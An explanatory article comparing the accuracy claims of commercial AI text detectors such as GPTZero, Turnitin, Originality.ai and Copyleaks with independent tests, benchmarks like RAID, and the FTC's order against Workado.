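# AI text detectors: the accuracy that GPTZero, Turnitin, Originality.ai and Copyleaks advertise and what independent tests find

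## What the companies claim and what their figures measure

AI text detectors are programs that estimate whether a text came from a person or from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Teachers use them on coursework, and editors and web publishers use them on articles and reviews. Many commercial detectors appeared within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool* (2023), Turnitin built its detector into a plagiarism checker that 2.1 million teachers and 62 million students already used. Its best-known competitors include GPTZero, Copyleaks and Originality.ai. Originality.ai caters mainly to marketers and web publishers.

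All four companies have advertised figures of 97% or more, usually with a claim that the detector wrongly flags no more than 1% of human writing. Most of these figures come from the companies' own tests. Some measure the share of AI texts caught, others measure the share of all texts labelled correctly, and one often-repeated figure measures neither.

### From a text to a verdict

*Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It*, by Originality.ai's founder (Gillham, 2026), describes three kinds of detector. A feature-based detector measures properties of the text, such as perplexity (how badly a language model predicts each next word) and burstiness (whether words come in clusters), and counts predictable, even prose as a sign of AI. A "zero-shot" detector estimates how likely an existing language model would have been to produce the text. The third kind is a language model trained on a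 large collection of texts of known origin to tell AI text from human text. Originality.ai and GPTZero both use this approach.

GPTZero has published the most detail. In *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a training collection of roughly 28 million documents, of which 16 million are news articles and only 234,000 are essays. When a user submits a text, the software cleans up the spacing and splits long documents into windows. For each window, the model produces three probabilities (human, AI, or a mixture of both), plus an AI probability for every sentence. The software combines the results from the windows, then changes low-confidence "AI" and "mixed" predictions to "human". The company does this because most users never choose a cut-off and a false accusation can harm the writer. Some of GPTZero's misses therefore result from a deliberate preference for avoiding false accusations,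 which the company states on its technology page.

The mixed verdict, a label for texts that are partly human and partly AI, is meant to clarify what a percentage refers to. If a detector has only two labels, a score of "50% AI" could mean that AI wrote half the text or that there is a 50% chance AI wrote all of it. Turnitin's percentage refers to the share of the text, so a score of 20% means that the software classifies about a fifth of the document as AI writing, not that there is a 20% chance the student cheated.

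A detector labels a text AI-written when its score is above a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of human texts wrongly flagged but increases the number of AI texts missed. Copyleaks (2026) reports this trade-off in its own test of three sensitivity settings. The most cautious setting wrongly flagged 0.16% of human texts and missed 0.88% of AI texts. The default setting, which produces the verdict an ordinary user sees, wrongly flagged 0.30% and missed 0.64%. The most sensitive setting wrongly flagged 0.66% and missed 0.49%.

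Moving the threshold does not always change much. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran GPTZero on 336 research abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and on AI rewrites of them, most of which were edits of the original wording. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of originals it flagged from 10.1% to 8.6% and raised the share of rewrites it missed from 37.6% to 38.6%. Some of the originals may have been written with AI help, so some of these flags may be correct. Most scores were presumably close to 0 or 1, so the change in threshold did not affect them.

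### Accuracy and the two error rates

The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector labels as AI-written. The false-negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to label as such. The detection rate, which technical papers call recall, is 100% minus the false-negative rate. Accuracy is the share of all test texts, human and AI, that the detector labels correctly.

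Accuracy therefore depends on the make-up of the test set. If h is the human share of the set, F the false-positive rate and D the detection rate, then:

accuracy = h × (1 − F) + (1 − h) × D

A detector's overall accuracy depends on the mix of human and AI texts it is tested on. A detector that catches 80% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones is 89.5% accurate on a set that is half human and half AI. On a set that is 90% human, its accuracy rises to 97.1%, although it still misses one AI text in five. A program that labelled every text human would be 90% accurate on that second set. Such a mix is plausible. By 14 May 2023, Turnitin (2023) had processed 38.5 million submissions and, by its own detector's count, found more than 20% AI writing in 9.6% of them.

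Even on a balanced set, accuracy conceals which mistake a detector makes. Tian, Cui and Adam, in *How AI Detection Benchmarking Works at GPTZero*, report 99% accuracy for the GPTZero of November 2023. Behind that number lay a false-negative rate of 0% and a false-positive rate of 2%. Swap the two rates and the accuracy is still 99%, but the detector is a good deal safer to use on students. (On the same page the company promises a false-positive rate of no more than 1%.)

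### The advertised figures

Two months before launching its AI detector in April 2023, Turnitin announced that the detector identified 97% of writing by ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3, with fewer than 1 false positive in 100. Times Higher Education reported the claim in *Turnitin announces AI detector with ‘97 per cent accuracy’* (2023), although 97% was the detection rate rather than overall accuracy. The figure came from Turnitin's laboratory, and nobody outside the company had checked it.

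The table lists this alongside later claims. GPTZero's include those in *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, a post updated quarterly in which Adam and Cui compare the detector with its competitors. Copyleaks advertises one false-positive rate on its product page and reports a different one in its test of the current version.

| Detector | Date of claim | Accuracy or detection rate | False-positive rate | Source |
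|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | February 2023 | 97% detection | under 1% | Times Higher Education |
| Turnitin | May 2023 | no new figure | under 1%, for scores above 20% | Turnitin |
| GPTZero | 2024 | 99% accuracy | at most 1% | Tian and colleagues |
| GPTZero 4.1b | February 2026 | 98.7–99.9% accuracy | under 1% | Adam and colleagues |
| GPTZero 4.3b | 2026 | 99.76% accuracy | 0.08% | Adam and Cui |
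| GPTZero 5.0 | undated | 99.9% accuracy | below 0.03% | GPTZero |
| Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.1 | October 2024 | over 99% accuracy | under 3% | Gillham |
| Originality.ai Lite 1.0.2 | September 2025 | 99% accuracy | 0.5% | Gillham |
| Originality.ai 5.0 and 5.0 Max | October 2026 | over 99% accuracy | none in the release history | Gillham |
| Copyleaks, product page | undated | over 99% accuracy | 0.03% | Copyleaks |
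| Copyleaks V11 | September 2026 | 99.36% detection | 0.30% | Copyleaks |

In spring 2023 Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, told EdWeek Market Brief that to stay under 1% false positives "we only flag something when we are 98 percent sure". That figure is a confidence level drawn from laboratory data, though people often repeat it as an accuracy of 98%. It doesn't measure how much AI writing falls below the threshold, and a threshold that high must let some through. Turnitin accepted this knowingly. In *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, Chechitelli gives the aim as "to ensure that students are not falsely accused of any misconduct".

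Turnitin acknowledged in May 2023 that its detector's results had differed from those in the laboratory once teachers began using it. The company ran the software on 800,000 pieces of academic writing from before ChatGPT's release. This is a sensible way to measure false positives, because hardly any of the writers could have had help from an LLM, but it can't measure how often the detector misses AI writing. Turnitin found that false positives were more common where the software reported less than 20% AI writing. It put an asterisk on scores below that level, raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300, and changed how it treats a document's opening and closing sentences, which had also caused problems.

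Turnitin also narrowed the claim, applying the rate of under 1% only to documents that scored above 20%. A student's essay written without an LLM could score 12%, marked with an asterisk, without counting as an error in the advertised rate. The company did not give a rate for lower scores or the number of errors among the 800,000 papers.

The company also quotes a sentence-level false-positive rate of about 4%, but the name is misleading. Chechitelli explains in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* that about 4 in every 100 sentences the software highlights are human-written. A false-positive rate usually means the share of human-written sentences that are wrongly highlighted, so the 4% can't be compared directly with the 1%. Of the wrongly highlighted sentences, 54% were right next to actual AI writing.

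GPTZero's 2026 figures come from tests on newer LLMs. Adam and colleagues tested version 4.1b on scientific abstracts, creative writing, essays, peer reviews and product reviews, with 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts of each kind. The AI texts came in equal numbers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. Accuracy averaged 99.4%. Adam and Cui then tested version 4.3b on the same kinds of text, except abstracts, and measured 99.76% accuracy and a 99.60% detection rate. Their false-positive rate of 0.08% amounts to three errors in 4,000 human texts, so few that chance could have changed the rate noticeably. They count every verdict other than "human" as AI, so a "mixed" verdict is a correct detection if the text is AI and a false positive if it is human.

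It is less clear how well such results carry over to other writing. Adam and Cui took the human texts from GPTZero's own database, excluding those used in training, and generated the AI versions with their own prompts. The company's paper calls performance on data resembling the training data "overly optimistic" and warns that the lack of standard test sets invites cherry-picking. The benchmarking post also includes a harder set of 1,000 AI texts altered by paraphrasing or by humanizers, commercial services that rewrite AI text so that detectors take it for human writing. The detection rate dropped to 91.8% on this set.

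GPTZero reports that version 5.0 produced no false positives on 10,402 student essays from the PERSUADE 2.0 collection, including 914 by English language learners. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 0.03% for the whole collection, which is in line with the advertised rate, and 0.33% for the language learners alone.

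Detectors with nearly the same advertised accuracy can differ in how often they flag human writing as AI-generated. In September 2025, Originality.ai offered Lite 1.0.2 with 99% accuracy and a 0.5% false-positive rate, and Turbo 3.0.2 with "99%+" accuracy and a 1.5% false-positive rate. By these figures, Turbo wrongly flagged three times as many human texts as Lite. Jon Gillham, the company's founder, tells readers not to trust a single accuracy number without context. He also opposes disciplinary action based on scores alone, because even a low false-positive rate is "still too high to be relied upon".

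Copyleaks used far larger test sets. Its quality-assurance team ran V11 on 326,120 human texts and 128,225 AI texts, all in English. The errors on human texts add up to 993 across the categories, or 0.30% (the total row misprints the sum as 923). Copyleaks wrongly flagged 6 of 74,212 student essays, less than 0.01%, but 828 of 115,893 articles, blogs and social media posts, about 0.7%. A different mix of categories could have made the overall rate several times lower or about twice as high. The 0.03% on the product page matches the 99.97% accuracy on human texts given there for English, but it is a tenth of the rate the company measured for V11 at the default setting. The test report is a better guide for buyers because it at least gives a version and a date.

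Results also differ when a competitor runs the tests. Adam and Cui, testing for GPTZero, found that Originality.ai's Lite 1.0.2 had a false-positive rate of 1.88% on average and 5.3% on peer reviews, against the advertised 0.5%. In another comparison, GPTZero measured Originality.ai's accuracy at 83.0% on 3,000 texts. A competitor has reason to choose texts on which its own detector does well, so these figures deserve as much suspicion as the advertised ones. Adam and Cui could not test Turnitin, which limits access to educators, or Copyleaks, which had blocked GPTZero's account.

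Many of the later tests include Pangram, another commercial detector, for comparison. Adam and Cui found that its version 3.2 was 97.78% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 0.10% and a detection rate of 95.66%.

### The order against Workado

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law on deceptive advertising, announced a settlement with Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, over its claim that its AI Content Detector was 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Workado had told customers that it developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's users were submitting marketing copy.

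The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The FTC describes the 53% result in two ways. It is far below 98% on either description, but whether the coin comparison is fair depends on which is right. The agency's announcement describes the figure as accuracy on general-purpose content. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes it as correctly classifying "non-academic AI-generated text", which sounds like a detection rate. A detector that caught 53% of AI texts and flagged very few human ones would be weak, but much better than a coin toss, which would flag half of each.

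Under the order, Workado may make a claim about a detector's effectiveness only if the claim is not misleading and the company already holds "competent and reliable evidence" for it, sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado must keep that evidence and post a description of it on its website within a day of making the claim. The order does not prescribe a test set or a minimum accuracy. The commissioners gave final approval by three votes to none. *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, dates the approval to 28 August 2025. CyberScoop reported that Workado did not admit wrongdoing. The order applies only to Workado and lasts 20 years, with some exceptions. Each violation may cost the company up to $53,088.

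## Tests that take each detector's own verdict

One way to check an advertised figure is to give the detector texts of known origin and record the verdict an ordinary user would see. The tester keeps the company's threshold, so the result reflects the company's compromise between falsely flagging human writing and missing AI text. Many of these tests are small, partly because testers submit texts by hand to websites with length limits.

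### Fourteen tools in spring 2023

Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, ran 54 documents through 14 detectors between March and May 2023. The eight authors and a collaborator each supplied six documents:

- an English text of about 10,000 characters, at undergraduate level
- a text of similar length in another language, such as Czech or Latvian, which DeepL or Google Translate turned into English
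- two texts by the ChatGPT of February 2023, left as they were
- a ChatGPT text that the researcher edited by hand, swapping in synonyms and reordering parts of sentences
- a ChatGPT text that the paraphrasing tool QuillBot rewrote.

The human texts had never been online or attached to an email, so neither a language model nor a detector could have trained on them.

Most of the tools returned a percentage, which the authors sorted into five bands. An AI document counted as correctly classified if the tool rated it at least 80% AI, as partly correct from 60% to 80%, and as unclear from 40% to 60%. Lower scores counted as partly or wholly wrong. The same bands applied in reverse to human documents. Four tools gave verdicts in words, and the authors assigned each phrase to a band. GPTZero used three phrases: "likely to be written entirely by human", "may include parts written by AI" and "likely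 to be written entirely by AI". The second counted as partly correct for an AI document and partly wrong for a human one.

The paper's main accuracy figure counts only fully correct verdicts. Turnitin came first with 41 of 54 documents (76%), and GPTZero tied for eighth with 29 (54%). The authors used a looser rule for the two kinds of error because they assumed that a typical teacher would also accuse a student after a partly positive verdict. The table gives the errors under that rule, out of nine documents of each type.

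| Document type | Error | Turnitin | GPTZero | Average rate, all 14 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, English | flagged | 0 | 3 | 2.4% |
| Human, machine-translated | flagged | 0 | 6 | 11.1% |
| ChatGPT, first set | missed | 0 | 1 | 19.8% |
| ChatGPT, second set | missed | 0 | 0 | 21.4% |
| ChatGPT, edited by hand | missed | 4 | 1 | 51.6% |
| ChatGPT, paraphrased | missed | 6 | 1 | 71.4% |

Turnitin flagged none of the 18 human documents and missed 10 of the 36 AI documents, all 10 of which had been edited or paraphrased. It caught all 18 unaltered ChatGPT texts, compared with the 97% detection rate it had advertised for ChatGPT's writing. GPTZero missed only 3 of the 36 AI documents but flagged 9 of the 18 human ones. Much of both results came from its vague middle verdict, "may include parts written by AI", which it gave to all nine of those human documents and to 10 of the 16 altered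 AI texts it caught.

GPTZero's 50% false-positive rate is the share of human documents it flagged, and it holds only if a teacher treats "may include parts" as an accusation. The paper's claim that half of GPTZero's positive classifications would be false accusations does not follow from its tables. GPTZero gave 42 positive verdicts, 33 on AI documents and 9 on human ones, so about a fifth were false. But the test used twice as many AI documents as human ones. In a class where most students write their own essays, a much larger share of GPTZero's positive verdicts would be false.

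The preprint and the journal version, Weber-Wulff et al. (2023), report the same counts. Schmitt and Trevisiol (2024), in *How useful are AI text detection tools?*, date the journal version to 25 December 2023. The journal version corrects the preprint's formula for false accusations, which divided by all 54 documents and would have put GPTZero at 17%. The table beside that formula already used only the 18 human documents. The printed formula for missed texts still doesn't match the table, because it leaves out "unclear" verdicts that the table includes. Three of Turnitin's ten misses were unclear, so the formula gives a miss rate of 19% and the table 28%.

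The journal version also gives a second accuracy score, which counts partly correct verdicts as correct. On that score, Turnitin rises to 81% and GPTZero to 78%, which moves GPTZero from joint eighth to third. The authors nevertheless kept their earlier remark that the scoring method has "almost no influence on the ranking".

The conditions favoured Turnitin in some respects. The company approached the researchers and offered a login, and the researchers caution that it knew the documents were part of a test. It is hard to tell how much this helped, since PlagiarismCheck also knew and finished thirteenth, with 39%. Length may have mattered more, because the free version of GPTZero accepted at most 5,000 characters. The testers had to cut the human documents roughly in half for GPTZero, whereas Turnitin accepted them whole.

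The scoring bands also suit some tools better than others, because they treat a percentage as the probability that a text is AI-written, while Turnitin's percentage is the share of the text it flags as AI-written. A human essay with 15% of its text flagged would have counted as fully correct. Turnitin's perfect result on the 18 human documents therefore means that each scored below 20%. The company used the same cut-off in its advertised rate a month later.

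The 14 tools did not include Originality.ai or Copyleaks. One of them was the detector from Content at Scale, the company whose accuracy claim later led to the FTC's order, and it missed all 36 AI documents. Some tools were also inconsistent. For example, one called Check for AI rated the same document low risk and then, five days later, high risk.

### How many documents a 1% claim needs

The 3/n rule of thumb becomes rough when a sample is very small, but it rests on an exact formula. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share p of human documents. If the documents are independent, the chance that it flags none of n documents is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

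p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Turnitin wrongly flagged none of the 18 human-written documents, so the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is 15.3%. For the nine written in English, the limit is 28%. A detector that wrongly flags one human essay in 20 would still have a 40% chance of flagging none of the 18. The result is consistent with Turnitin's claimed rate of under 1%, but also with rates too high for a university to accept.

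To support "under 1%" with 95% confidence, a tester needs at least 299 documents on which the detector makes no errors, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. If the detector makes one error, the tester needs 473. The 0.30% that Copyleaks measured for its current version would require about 1,000 documents without an error, and the 0.03% on its product page would require about 10,000.

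Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting one. GPTZero flagged three of the nine English texts, and a detector that flags 1% of such texts would flag that many less than once in 10,000 such tests. This is evidence against the March 2023 version of GPTZero, but it does not refute the company's advertised figures, which date from 2024 onwards and describe later versions.

### Epoch AI's test of 2026

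Epoch AI, a research group, used a much larger sample in 2026. It tested Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero's model of 11 May 2026 and Originality.ai's Turbo 3.0.2 on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each. The passages all dated from before 2022 and came from 99 well-known writers, split equally among bloggers, fiction writers and scientists.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote the AI texts. For each writer, Epoch AI showed the model five real passages and asked for a new piece in the same style, on a subject of the model's choice. Epoch AI then reduced that subject to a plain prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog, and the same model wrote another piece from that prompt alone. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted passages on matching topics. Epoch AI removed titles and headings because they might have revealed which texts were AI-written.

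The test recorded each detector's default verdict. It counted every "mixed" verdict as an error, because no passage combined human and AI writing.

| Passages | Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, all 495 | flagged | 0 | 0 | 19 (3.8%) |
| Human, 165 fiction | flagged | 0 | 0 | 16 (9.7%) |
| AI, 297 plain prompts | missed | 0 | 2 (0.7%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| AI, 297 imitations | missed | 30 (10.1%) | 32 (10.8%) | 53 (17.8%) |
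| AI, 99 scientific imitations | missed | 25 (25%) | 24 (24%) | 29 (29%) |

All three detectors did about as well as the companies advertise on text that AI models wrote from plain prompts. The models were recent, so the detectors can recognise more than the ChatGPT of 2023.

The clean records of Pangram and GPTZero on human writing look like strong support for a rate under 1%, since 495 is well above 299. But the calculation assumes independent documents, and Epoch AI took five passages from each author, sometimes more than one from the same work. A detector that mistakes one page of a writer's prose for AI is more likely to mistake the next page too, so a fifth passage adds less information than the first. If ρ is the correlation between a detector's errors on two passages by the same author, the sample is worth

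495 / (1 + 4ρ)

independent passages. With no correlation, that is all 495, and the upper limit on the false-positive rate is 0.6%. With perfect correlation only the 99 authors count, and the limit is 3%. The result supports "under 1%" as long as ρ is below about 0.16, which is possible but not something the test establishes.

The false-positive rates may also be too low, because companies might have trained their detectors on some of the same published blogs, stories and scientific papers. The unpublished documents in the 2023 test avoided this problem, but there were only 18 of them.

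Originality.ai's 19 errors put its error rate at two and a half times the 1.5% that the company advertised for the same version. Fiction accounted for 16 of them. On blogs and scientific writing, which are closer to what its customers in web publishing would submit, it flagged 3 of 330 passages, or 0.9%, which is within the advertised rate. The fiction figure is less certain than it looks, because the 16 passages could come from as few as 4 of the 33 fiction writers. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* mentions an earlier Authors Guild test in which Originality.ai reliably recognised human texts.

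Imitation weakened all three detectors, especially on scientific prose. Pangram missed 1 of 99 imitations of fiction and 25 of 99 imitations of scientific prose. The worst results were for individual models' scientific passages. Pangram missed 16 of 33 by Gemini, GPTZero missed 12 of the same 33, and Originality.ai missed 13 of 33 by GPT-5.5. With only 33 passages behind each of these rates, they could be off by 15 points or more in either direction, but all three detectors were weaker overall on scientific prose.

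Some of the misses were "mixed" verdicts, which would have alerted a careful reader. Counting them as detections lowers Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Originality.ai does not give "mixed" verdicts.

A student could try the same method by pasting a few old essays into a chatbot. It might work less well because the models' training data probably included the prose of well-known writers but not the student's. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing tools or hand editing, so its figures can't be compared directly with the misses on altered text in 2023.

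### Copyleaks and DeepSeek's writing

Neither of these tests included Copyleaks. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors*, Alshammari and Rao (2025) tested Copyleaks, GPTZero and four other tools in March 2025 on text by the Chinese model DeepSeek. They collected 49 questions with human answers from 2011 to 2021, mostly from the question-and-answer sites Quora and Academia Stack Exchange. They had DeepSeek-V3 answer the same questions, then paraphrased its answers with QuillBot. They also took 49 answers from DeepThink, DeepSeek's reasoning mode, and made two paraphrases of each, one with a standard setting and one with a "humanize" setting meant to make the text sound like a person's.

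| Text, 49 samples each | Copyleaks | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3, paraphrased | 93.5% | 92.6% |
| DeepThink | 99.7% | 94.1% |
| DeepThink, standard paraphrase | 81.2% | 82.3% |
| DeepThink, "humanize" paraphrase | 71% | 52% |

The paper calls these figures accuracy, but each is the average of the AI percentages that the detector gave the 49 texts. An average of 71% could mean that Copyleaks scored 71% of the texts at 100 and the rest at 0, and so missed 29% of them. It could also mean that every text scored 71, and a cut-off of 50 would have caught them all. The drop from 99.7% to 71% shows that paraphrasing lowered Copyleaks's scores, but the 71% can't be compared with the company's advertised detection rate.

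Copyleaks flagged none of the 49 human answers. By the formula above, that is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 5.9%, about 20 times the 0.30% in the company's own test of its current version. The researchers had to shorten some samples to fit length limits, and even with paid subscriptions they used up their allowance before finishing 30 samples. The test is a reasonable sign that Copyleaks could recognise a new model's unaltered writing within months of its release, but it offers little evidence about rare errors.

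### Turnitin on partly AI-written essays

Students who use AI often submit essays that mix AI text with their own writing, and for these essays Turnitin's percentage matters more than a yes-or-no verdict. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a study by Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University, published in *Education and Information Technologies*. He ran 81 essays through Turnitin, ranging from wholly human to wholly AI. The AI text came from ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini.

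Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human essays, but its AI percentages were less reliable. They were often too high when AI had written 15% to 40% of an essay's words, and consistently too low when it had written 70% to 100%.

Both errors are consistent with what Turnitin has disclosed about its software. The human-written sentences it wrongly highlights tend to be next to AI writing, so a few AI paragraphs may cause nearby human sentences to be counted as AI. Its high threshold also causes it to miss some AI sentences. The overestimate is more serious for students because it can make light use of AI, which a university may permit, look like heavy use.

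Atamhenwan also runs an AI education company, and he argues that universities should design assessments that do not need detectors. He told Times Higher Education that students who use AI openly and within the rules "have nothing to fear". The sample is too small to justify that much reassurance. Only some of the 81 essays were human-written, and even if all of them had been, finding no false positives would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 3.6%.

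Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, replied that "papers with more AI writing receive higher AI scores". He added that the study used a small set of artificially mixed documents and that real submissions could give different results. Both points are fair, but they support the score only as a rough indicator, and a teacher who reads 35% as the share of a paper that AI wrote would still be misled.

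Wageningen University's guidance for examiners, *AI Detection with Turnitin*, reports less favourable results from the university's own undated test. About one in 75 wholly human samples scored above 20%, which the university rounds to 1.5%, and the share rose to 3% after Grammarly had corrected the spelling and grammar. The 1.5% is above the advertised 1%, but if it reflects a single false positive in 75 samples, a detector with a true false positive rate of exactly 1% would produce at least one in a sample that size more than half the time.

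The misses are harder to attribute to chance. Turnitin failed to detect about 30% of Wageningen's wholly AI-written samples, whereas in April 2023 it had caught all 18 unaltered ChatGPT texts. Wageningen counted any score above 20% as a detection, while Weber-Wulff and colleagues required at least 60%, so a stricter standard can't explain the difference. The choice of AI models probably explains much of it, because Wageningen used several and Turnitin's detection rate varied significantly among them.

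## Benchmarks that compare detectors at a fixed false-positive rate

Wageningen University and Weber-Wulff's team used different score thresholds to separate human from AI writing, so their detection rates for Turnitin are hard to compare. Different detectors are hard to compare for the same reason, because each company picks its own threshold and any detector can catch more AI text by also flagging more human text. Some testers therefore set the thresholds themselves so that every detector wrongly flags the same share of human texts, then compare how much AI text each one catches.

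### How the method works

The tester needs the detector's numerical score for each text, not just its verdict. The test has three steps:

1. Run human-written texts through the detector and record their scores.
2. Choose the threshold at which the detector flags a fixed share of those texts, such as 5%.
3. Run AI-written texts through the detector and count how many score at or above that threshold.

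For example, with 200 human texts and a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the tenth-highest human score. The detection rate is the share of AI texts that score at or above it.

Fixing the false-positive rate makes detectors with different scoring scales comparable. A score of 0.5 can mean different things on two detectors, so the benchmark compares the share of AI texts each one catches when it flags, for example, 5% of human texts. The result does not describe what an ordinary user would see, because the user gets the company's threshold, which may be much stricter, and has no texts of known origin with which to adjust it.

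### RAID

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method on a very large scale, starting with 14,971 human texts of eight kinds: scientific abstracts, book summaries, news, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia introductions. Eleven language models then wrote a counterpart to each text from little more than its title.

The researchers also had each model generate text in two ways: always taking the most probable next word, or drawing one at random according to the probabilities. Only the openly available models offered a penalty for repetition, so they did each with and without it, producing four versions of each text where the other models produced two. In total, the models generated 509,014 texts. Eleven kinds of alteration, such as paraphrasing and misspelling, raised the total to over 6 million.

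The team tested eight open-source detectors and four commercial ones (GPTZero, Originality.ai, Winston and ZeroGPT). It did not test Turnitin or Copyleaks. The GPTZero and Originality.ai results date from January 2024, and the newest OpenAI model in the test was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the figures don't describe current detectors or current AI writing.

RAID's main figure is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 5%, which the paper calls accuracy. Originality.ai had the highest overall rate of the 12 detectors, at 85.0%, while GPTZero caught 66.5%. The table breaks these figures down by AI model, for unaltered texts.

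| AI model | Type | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | chat | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4 | chat | 97.1% | 89.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | chat | 98.5% | 94.7% |
| Mistral 7B | chat | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| MPT-30B | chat | 85.9% | 76.2% |
| Cohere | chat | 74.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-3 | non-chat | 70.1% | 98.2% |
| Cohere | non-chat | 43.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-2 | non-chat | 38.8% | 99.1% |
| Mistral 7B | non-chat | 28.9% | 71.0% |
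| MPT-30B | non-chat | 24.8% | 58.1% |
| All 11 | | 66.5% | 85.0% |

The gap between the two detectors comes almost entirely from the non-chat models, most of which are base models, which continue a text rather than answer requests. When each model is weighted by its number of texts, GPTZero caught about 92% of the chat models' writing and Originality.ai about 90%. On the non-chat models, GPTZero caught 37% and Originality.ai 79%. A student in 2024 would almost certainly have used a chat model, so the overall figures make GPTZero look much worse for a school than it was.

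Sampling also had a large effect. When the open chat models always took the most likely word, GPTZero caught 98.8% of their texts. With random sampling and the repetition penalty, it caught 82.5%, and Originality.ai's rate fell from 98.6% to 72.5%. People who run a model themselves can change these settings, which chatbot websites usually don't allow.

### Thresholds and low false-positive rates

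Dugan and colleagues had to lower GPTZero's threshold to between 0.031 and 0.125, depending on the kind of text, to make it flag 5% of human texts. They report that it flagged 0.00% of human texts at a more ordinary threshold of 0.5. A user at that setting would have seen far fewer false accusations than in the benchmark, and GPTZero would have caught the same share of AI texts or a smaller one.

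The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0.25% for Originality.ai at a threshold of 0.5, but this conflicts with its own list of thresholds. Originality.ai flagged 5% of the human Wikipedia texts at a threshold of 0.938 and 5% of the human recipes at 0.750, and lowering the threshold to 0.5 cannot reduce those rates. Since Wikipedia texts and recipes make up about a quarter of the human texts, the overall rate at 0.5 must have been at least 1.3%.

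Some detectors could not reach a low false-positive rate at any threshold. ZeroGPT could not go below 16.9%, against a target of 5%. It gave its top score to about half of the human recipes and Wikipedia texts, so any threshold that cleared them would also clear every AI text. Its 65.5% detection rate is therefore not comparable with GPTZero's 66.5%. Originality.ai could not go below 0.62%, so at the time it could not meet a 0.5% limit.

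The human abstracts are a weak point in the benchmark because they all come from papers dated 2023 or later, and some of the writers may have had help from ChatGPT. The researchers chose recent papers to be sure that the language models had not memorised them.

### Altered texts

The alterations affected the two detectors differently. One character-level change, invisible to an ordinary reader, cut Originality.ai's detection rate from 85.0% to 9.3%, but GPTZero's only from 66.5% to 66.2%. Paraphrasing raised Originality.ai's rate to 96.7% and lowered GPTZero's slightly, to 64.0%. GPTZero's lowest rate was 56.5%, when the capitalisation of some words was changed.

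Paraphrasing made AI text easier to catch in RAID, although it had hidden six of nine ChatGPT documents from Turnitin in 2023. A possible reason is that RAID's paraphrasing tool was itself a language model. Dugan and colleagues saw the same effect in an open-source detector and suggest that the rewriting brought the texts closer to what that detector had trained on. A result for one paraphrasing tool may not hold for another.

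### The leaderboard and the 2025 shared task

RAID has a public leaderboard. Developers can download most of the texts, labeled as human or AI, and may train on them. About a tenth of the texts are unlabeled and serve as the test set. According to the RAID project page, developers run their own detectors on this set and upload the predictions, which a program scores. The leaderboard separately lists detectors trained on RAID, but it relies on developers to disclose that training.

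Dugan and colleagues predicted that developers would tune their detectors to the features the benchmark covers, causing overfitting (good scores that do not carry over to other texts) "even if detectors are not explicitly trained on examples". They hoped that hidden test data and regular new versions would limit the problem.

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition built on RAID, with 23 detectors from nine teams. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best entry from the technology contractor Leidos caught 99.4% of unaltered AI texts, and Pangram caught 99.3%. Both teams caught 97.7% when altered texts were included. GPTZero and Originality.ai did not take part.

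The organisers wanted to know whether one detector could learn to recognise many known AI models and kinds of writing, so they let the teams train on all of them. Pangram searched the training set for the AI texts on which its detector had erred most, added them and their human counterparts to its training data, and retrained. Two detectors in the competition, both built on the open language model RoBERTa-large, show how much training on the known models and kinds of writing can help. The older one, trained on GPT-2's writing, caught 55.7% of the AI texts. The other, which a team trained on RAID, caught 98.1%, though the team also used a training method that concentrates on difficult examples.

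The detectors may have learned partly from formatting. In RAID, all the AI recipes and none of the human ones had numbered steps, and many human abstracts contained line breaks that the AI versions lacked. When the organisers removed the most obvious formatting giveaways and retrained a smaller detector, its score fell three points, from 92.67% to 89.67%, though subtler giveaways may remain. The organisers also warn that success on known models does not imply success on new ones.

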